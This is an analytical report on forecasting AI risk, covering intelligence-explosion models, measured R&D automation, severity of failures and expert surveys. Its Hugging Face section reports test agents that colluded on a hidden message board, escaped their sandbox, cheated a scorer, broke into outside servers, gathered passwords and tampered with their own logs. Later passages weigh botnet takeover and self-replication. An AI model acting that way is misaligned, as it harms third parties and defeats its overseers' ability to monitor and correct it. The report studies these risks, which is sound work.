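E is research labour, λ (lambda) is how much extra progress a larger workforce produces, β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ ÷ β. After full automation, E is proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, when software quality is about 360 times its starting level. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances alone take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings take 17 months in total.

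The 17 months are counted from full automation, not from today. The estimate depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the standard version of the model, where λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues mention this duplication too.

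If λ is set to 1, the result depends on β. If β falls as well, so that r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and there is no acceleration. So a tenfold speed-up could happen under some plausible assumptions but not under others.

### Compute, data and slow steps

Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues name three other frictions: limits on compute (computing power) and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time.

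Researchers need compute to test their ideas, but it is disputed whether experiments must get bigger as the largest training runs do. If they must, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion. However, researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and a more capable AI researcher might get better at this. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading AI researchers who think that a company employing all the most brilliant people in the world, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than is being made today. This supports scepticism about an explosion driven by software alone, though it is only an opinion.

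After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly got around this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change some code and measure what happens. It suits biology less well, because many experiments are slow, expensive or hard to interpret. In an explosion, AI might therefore get far ahead of people at programming well before it does at medicine.

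Tasks that are hard to automate limit how much AI can speed up research overall. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding instantaneous, they can work at most twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR argues similarly that faster coding at Anthropic can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. That other work may include designing new evaluations, since Kinniment and colleagues report that their staff found none of the models' designs useful.

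This arithmetic is also a reason to expect acceleration late in the process. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% limits the speed-up to ten times. Automating half of what remains raises the limit to 20 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore increases speed far more than automating the first few, so steady automation could produce a sudden acceleration near the end. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing all of that waiting would make the sessions five times faster without any improvement in the model, and competitive pressure gives companies an incentive to remove it.

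Training a frontier model can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with the tenfold calculation. In that calculation, each doubling of software quality from the third onwards takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep that pace, companies would have to make most of their gains by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training much quicker. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't know how far either could go.

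Ord studies this limit mathematically. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation instead took three months, and successive generations improved AI by 2, 4, 8 and 16 times, and so on, AI would improve about 1,000-fold in the first year and 67-million-fold in the second, which is faster than any exponential but still finite. So if training times can't fall below some minimum, his result rules out the most extreme version of an explosion, but it does little to rule out years of progress happening in months.

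### Is the loop already running?

To find out, one has to look inside AI companies, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic that AI wrote | Over 90% in November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic research and development work that AI "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| AI agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 5.7 in November | OpenAI |
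| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March, 46% in October | OpenAI |
| Anthropic employees' own estimate of their speed-up | 12 times in October | Informal staff polls |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with earlier | 1.9 times as fast | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Anthropic's automation index sorts work into six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "Leads", AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. More than 90% of the work is at or above the next level down, where AI does large pieces under close direction. No measured type of work is fully autonomous. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is large, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

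These figures mostly measure how much work AI does, which can rise without research speeding up. Pistillo and colleagues warn that counts of code and agent workdays risk measuring quantity instead of quality. An agent can write ten versions of a program where a person would have written one. OpenAI's success rates are more informative, but they vary widely by type of task, and the least automated types could slow the rest.

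Naam's criticism of the benchmarks applies here too. As long as AI is unreliable, people have to check its work, and checking becomes the bottleneck. This would explain why very large gains for individuals might produce only a modest gain for a company. For example, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster but didn't speed up the rest, overall progress would only double.

Anthropic's public report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just under a doubling. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public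 statement was therefore defensible, but it made the speed-up sound further below two than Anthropic's evidence suggested.

METR published two reports on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The longer report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the 11-week investigation that also produced the index figure. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff disagreed with one another about the evidence, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or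 3.

METR's estimate of the index speed-up depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, with 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

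METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR gave little weight to the staff polls, in which employees claimed a 12-fold speed-up, because people answered them with little thought and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, including for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

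Outsiders can't check much of this because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR has no direct financial reason to please Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

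Even if the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, r could still be below 1. People remain in charge of the research, and a tool that makes them twice as fast could produce a single lasting rise in speed with no further acceleration. The company also kept adding compute, even if no faster than before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) defines a stricter test, called self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress must keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues, who draw on that work, conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but that newer systems are probably getting close.

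METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi reads the report as showing that no clear bottleneck stands in the way, a stronger claim than METR makes. He also points out that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

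### From the evidence to a probability

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion is possible but don't estimate its probability. A forecaster who needs an estimate can start with the probabilities of three events, each assuming that the earlier ones happen: AI research is fully automated by a given date, r stays above 1 for long enough to matter, and compute, data and training times don't prevent a large speed-up.

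Treating each published interval for r as a bell curve gives a chance of about 50% to 97% that r is above 1, depending on the subfield and on whether the curve uses an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. Growth in compute probably inflated the estimates of r, so a cautious forecaster would go lower. There is hardly any direct evidence for the last part, so that number has to be a judgement.

In an invented example, someone who gives 60% to full automation by the end of 2029, 80% to a high enough r and 70% to the absence of other obstacles multiplies these to get a 34% chance of a large speed-up. Someone who gives 30%, 50% and 20% gets 3%. Both sets of inputs are compatible with published research, though the resulting chances differ by a factor of 11.

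The parts also affect one another. If AI can automate the last and hardest research tasks, it may well also be good at designing experiments that need little compute, so a forecaster should then raise the chance of getting past the compute limit. Multiplying three numbers chosen separately would therefore give too low an answer.

Better data could narrow the range considerably. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI agents. Only the companies have those figures. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such information.

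## Estimating how much harm a failure could do

According to premise 2, the severity of a failure grows with capability. That isn't true of every capability, since a chess program can get stronger without getting more dangerous. A failure can also be severe without much capability. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that Microsoft estimated had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the crash directly cost America's largest companies $5.4 billion. The update did so much harm because airlines, banks and hospitals all relied on the same software.

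### How capability turns into harm

A more capable system can do more harm by several routes.

- Reach is what a system can get at and do by itself. A chatbot does harm through whoever acts on its answers, while an agent that can break into computers can do damage directly.
- A developer can run thousands of copies of one model. If the copies share what they learn, the first to find a weakness finds it for all of them.
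- People may depend heavily on the system, or on whatever it breaks.
- The failure may be hard to stop or reverse. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus or make stolen medical records secret again.
- The system may enable people to do harm that they couldn't have done, or couldn't have afforded, without it.

Reach grows most directly with capability. Dependence is up to whoever decides where to install a system, though people tend to rely more on systems that work well. Enabling more people mostly makes failures more frequent. If ten times as many criminals can run the same ransomware attack, there will be more attacks, each about as bad as before. Severity rises only if AI lets people do something worse than they otherwise could, or if so many attacks come at once that defenders can't keep up.

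When a failure spreads, the time it takes to stop it can matter more than anything else. Suppose an attacker starts with 100 hijacked machines and doubles the number every day. Defenders have 800 machines to clean up if they stop the attack after three days, but about 102,000 if they take ten, even though the attacker is no more capable.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is the best-documented case of AI agents doing damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could hack, with safeguards reduced to see their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible, and 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident.

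The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they turned an internal server into a message board, used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, and looked for answers on other companies' systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's findings that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

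Most had already obtained the answers by cheating. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer. They gained nothing, since OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

The damage was small. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied a limited amount of private data, some of which they put in a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models that users download, though the company was still checking whether customers were affected when it published the disclosure. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services as part of the incident.

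| Route | July 2026 | A worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Dozens of servers at one company | A supplier whose software runs everywhere |
| Copies | About 700 agents in the attack | Many more, cooperating better |
| Dependence | No known tampering with public models | Hospitals or payment systems go down |
| Stopping | Hugging Face contained it within days | Agents keep running on hijacked machines |
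| People enabled | None, since no person directed it | Criminals run similar agents on purpose |

The small amount of damage understates what the agents could have done. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and a human vandal with that access could have done far more harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were looking for test answers, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

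The defenders' record was mixed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, largely with its own AI. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, although one of OpenAI's teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board.

### Amodei's counterfactual

Amodei draws a much more alarming conclusion from the incident than its damage alone would support. He worries that by some time between March and September 2027, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could hold the whole internet in a persistent botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

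The inference assumes that capability grows while misalignment, the safeguards, and the defenders at Hugging Face and elsewhere all stay the same. OpenAI had partly switched off the safeguards for the test, and it later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

A less obvious assumption concerns the agents' aims. A swarm that is trying to pass a test has no particular reason to take over the whole internet. Greater capability might even have prevented this attack, because an agent that can solve its task honestly has less reason to cheat, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. But once models can solve a test, evaluators replace it with a harder one. OpenAI also saw agents drop their own tasks to collect access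 and passwords that might be useful to the group. Computing power is useful for almost any task, so a capable swarm could have a reason to hijack machines even if controlling the internet was not its aim.

Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would far exceed that of any past cyberattack. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion. Large botnets are not new. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) notes that the Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day, a decade ago, and peaked at over 600,000. In March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities moved against four botnets that had infected over 3 million devices between them, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. CrowdStrike's update hit fewer than three times as many machines, but businesses couldn't work without those machines, so the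 number of devices in a botnet is a poor guide to the damage it could do.

Security experts mostly criticize the idea that AI could take over the entire internet. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet has no central switch and no single operating system to compromise. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of running the agents. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little once it exists, but an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power. If the model is commercial, its provider can cut off access.

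These objections are strong against a takeover but much weaker against the damage figure. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and that persistent swarms could already do "many billions in damage". Moshe Vardi of Rice University similarly told CBS News that a disaster doesn't require the whole internet.

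Lee's objection exposes a gap in the argument. The July agents ran on OpenAI's chips, and OpenAI could stop them once it knew about them. A persistent swarm would have to keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. Large models are hard to move. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic.

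In October, Anthropic tried to close this gap with experiments on models of up to 30 billion parameters (about 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter), much smaller than frontier models. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that the models could do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves to new machines, and spread across a simplified test network, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic thinks the models could get the computing power they need by pooling cheap hijacked devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in this.

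The experiments make persistence more plausible, but for a weaker attacker than the models that broke into Hugging Face, since those are not the models that could most easily run on hijacked televisions. Amodei's scenario requires either small models that can hack about as well as the July swarm or better, or large models that can seize and hold computing power in data centres.

### What would count against the counterfactual by September 2027

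A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against Amodei, because he claims only that such a swarm could cause one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe by September 2027 is 5% if he is right. A year without one would then be 95% likely if he is right and about 100% likely if he is wrong, so someone who started out thinking he was 50% likely to be right should end at about 49%.

Some other results would be more informative.

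- Anthropic expects that smaller models could be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. If they still can't manage it in September 2027, the case for a persistent botnet would be much weaker.
- Evaluators could release a swarm of the strongest models, with safeguards off, into a large and varied simulated network whose defenders fight back. If the defenders reliably removed the agents within hours, the swarm would lack the persistence that the scenario needs.
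- OpenAI now has a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. A large and lasting fall in that tendency, with safeguards off and in tests that the models don't recognise, would undermine the assumption that misalignment stays the same. It wouldn't show that Amodei was wrong about what an equally misaligned swarm could do.

Another escape that did little damage would be harder to interpret, for the same reason July's was. Investigators would need to work out whether the agents had tried to do more and failed.

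### Cyber ranges and real attacks

Some of the best measurements of reach come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company with weak defences. AISI then built harder ranges, including one called Zero Energy that took five months to build. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two of that year's models had solved it.

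| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing valuable commercial research. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. AISI deliberately left no way in. The models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in the earlier ranges.

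AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one important Windows defence, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than intended. The network had automated protection but no human defenders. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or a human assistant could have helped the models further. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but warns that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

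The biggest limitation for estimating severity is that the range had no defenders. The test therefore couldn't measure how long a model could stay in a network once people were looking for it, or how much harm it could do in that time. The switch from total failure to total success also exaggerates the change, as all-or-nothing scoring usually does. Even so, the result weakens the argument that swarms would cost too much. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts at a network of this kind.

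Real attacks do not yet match what AI has done in laboratory tests. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. But according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, it found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lack, though they had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Anthropic (2026) similarly judges the added harm from AI-assisted attackers by how much AI increases an attack's speed, scale and depth.

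In late November a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that the department took online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. The prime minister said AI had enabled the attack but did not explain how, and other government statements were more cautious. The case is good evidence of how much people depend on such systems, but so far it shows little about AI.

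### The biology trial

In biology, the main worry is how many people AI could enable to do harm. Models do well on written tests of virology, but these tests don't show whether a beginner could do the work in a laboratory. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran the only randomised trial of this so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

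The primary endpoint, chosen in advance, was completing the workflow. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but no single task showed a significant difference. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

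So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates is from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, and the upper end would mean that AI had nearly doubled the rate. The trial is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. It doesn't show what late-2026 models would do, or how much AI would help someone who already had laboratory training.

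### From scores to expected damage

A few researchers have tried to turn capability scores into estimates of harm. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% at the time of the survey, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Even with AI that capable, the estimate was only 0.4% if companies safeguarded their models and the law required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

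Most of the experts expected AI to reach that score after 2030, but follow-up tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The risk may not have been 1.5% by then, because the experts were guessing how much a test score would help real attackers, and the later trial gives some reason to think that they overestimated this, at least for novices. The study also holds severity fixed at more than 100,000 deaths and estimates only the likelihood of such an event, so it supports the claim that AI raises expected harm, but not the claim that failures get worse.

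Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) analyse cyberattacks in more detail in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models, each for a different kind of attack, and broke each attack into steps. Human experts, and AI models acting as experts, then estimated how AI with a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. A simulation combined these estimates and their uncertainty, and in it AI consistently made attacks more effective.

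An example with invented numbers shows how such a model works. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Now suppose AI multiplies the number of groups by 1.5, the attempts per group by 2, the success rate by 1.4 and the damage per success by 1.2. The expected damage rises about fivefold, to $504 million a year, though no single factor has more than doubled.

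Errors multiply in the same way. If the experts put each of the four factors 1.5 times too high, their answer would be about five times too high, an error as large as the whole effect of AI in the example. Severity contributes only a factor of 1.2 to the fivefold increase, and the rest comes from more attacks and more successes. A model like this is useful for finding out which step matters most and for making people state their assumptions, but its total is not a measurement. The model also needs data on past attacks, so it is of little use for estimating the harm from an event such as Amodei's botnet, which has never happened.

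### Whether defence keeps up

AI helps defenders too. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the NCSC, lists ways AI could strengthen systems before an attack, improve detection and automate the response. Chan and colleagues think both threats and protections in digital fields could advance at the speed of AI. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

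Hugging Face's response in July fits the hopeful view of cyber defence, but Hugging Face is not a typical organisation. Haigh advises most organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days and to disconnect old systems they can't protect, and he admits that none of this advice is new. If so many organisations have failed to follow it, better defensive tools may also go unused. Whether severity rises in the next few years could depend more on how quickly ordinary organisations install defensive AI than on what it can do.

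### Whether better systems fail less

A more capable system also makes fewer accidental errors, such as misreading instructions or deleting the wrong files. This improves safety by making failures less likely, but it doesn't make them less severe. People also check a reliable system less and give it more important work. If a system makes a tenth as many mistakes but its users give it control of ten times as much money, the expected loss is unchanged.

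Cheating follows a different pattern from accidents. OpenAI reports that its models cheated in more complex ways as they became more capable, from finding answers on public websites to exploiting unknown flaws in the test software. A weaker agent would have given up on an impossible task much sooner and done no harm.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have a more general objection to inferring harm from capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. A system gets power when people give it access to things, and people do this slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, a system normally has to perform well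 on less important work first.

This gives society many chances to control what AI does, even if nobody can control how capable it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. Against misuse, they would put most of the effort into protecting the targets. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from and what it links to.

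The slow pace of adoption offered no protection in the July incident, because the agents used their capability to obtain power that nobody had given them. They gained access to the internet, to each other and to Hugging Face before OpenAI had deployed the main model involved to any customer.

The incident reflects much better on their recommendations. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already had a version of this monitoring but hadn't applied it to these tests. So the failure was partly an ordinary engineering problem, which developers can fix. It is uncertain whether such methods would work against a much more capable swarm, since these agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

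Developers' controls also don't stop people who run a model without them. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Sabin that some malicious users had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this is why the targets need protecting, and in the long run they may be right. But their own account of slow adoption applies to hospitals and government departments installing new defences, while a criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out.

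## Combining probability and harm into expected stakes

A forecaster can test premise 3 by comparing the expected loss from successive generations of a model. The figures in this example are invented and cover one year's use of each generation.

| Generation | Chance of a failure | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Second | 3% | $300 billion | $9 billion |
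| Third | 2% | $10 trillion | $200 billion |

The developers cut the chance of failure by a factor of 2.5, but severity grows by a factor of 1,000, so the expected loss rises 400-fold. This meets the condition in premise 3, that severity grows by a larger factor than probability falls. To hold the third generation's expected loss at $0.5 billion, developers would have to cut its chance of failure to one in 20,000.

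### Which input drives the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the expected loss in billions of dollars.

| Change | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 9 | 200 |
| Chance of failure stays at 5% | 0.5 | 15 | 500 |
| Chance of failure falls tenfold each generation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Loss only doubles each generation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Loss stays at $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

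Expected loss rises mainly because the loss itself grows about thirtyfold with each generation, so even a tenfold safety improvement each time doesn't stop the rise. With the original probabilities, expected loss would fall only if the loss grew by less than about 1.7 times in the first step and 1.5 times in the second. Large errors in the severity figures would therefore change the size of the increase but not its direction.

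Using one loss figure per generation also hides how much of the expected loss comes from unlikely, extreme outcomes. The third generation's 2% could consist of a 1.9% chance of losing $500 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $190 trillion. The expected loss would still be about $200 billion, but 95% of it would come from the one-in-a-thousand event. If the forecaster raised that event's chance to 0.2%, the expected loss would nearly double, and no data could show which probability was right.

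### Surveys of AI researchers

Estimates for the worst outcomes come mostly from asking people. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, which ran in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

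*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round, so the median has since doubled to 10% while the mean has barely moved. The doubling is weak evidence that researchers have become much more worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, and across three versions of the question 51% of the latest respondents gave 10% or more, so a slightly different sample could easily have produced a lower median.

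Expected stakes depend on whether a planner uses the mean or the median of people's probability estimates. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. A planner who thinks each person is equally likely to be right should use the mean, but one person's estimate then accounts for 9 of the 9.9 percentage points.

The result also depends on who replies. Only about 10% of the invited researchers did, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of about 50% to a similar question, but its respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk at Harvard, and the question was about "unimpeded" AI development.

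Small changes in wording can change forecasts substantially. In the 2024 round, researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigns respondents different wordings, so it can at least see how much the wording matters.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worries them. Portfolio reports that only 3% of respondents in a survey of that size named existential risk as their main concern. This gives a very different impression from the 10% figure, but the two results are compatible, since someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. Still, the 10% figure doesn't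 show that researchers think about extinction much, or that they have thought carefully about the number.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a narrower event with fixed dates. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts answered for a slow future, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answers follow.

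| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the three-generation example, better systems fail less often. But these experts expect that if AI progresses rapidly, the chance of a catastrophe will be about twelve times higher by 2030 and about five times higher by 2050 or 2100. If they are right, expected stakes rise with capability even if severity doesn't. Part of the increase comes from the speed of progress, though, because the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

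Combining the two futures into a single probability requires a timeline forecast to weight them. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress the remaining 70% gets 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% by 2100.

The panel also forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These totals already combine the number of crimes with the damage from each, and they differ by a factor of only about 1.5. The forecasts for ordinary cybercrime therefore don't support increases like those in the invented example, which would have to come from rare disasters.

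The probabilities are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the general public 35%.

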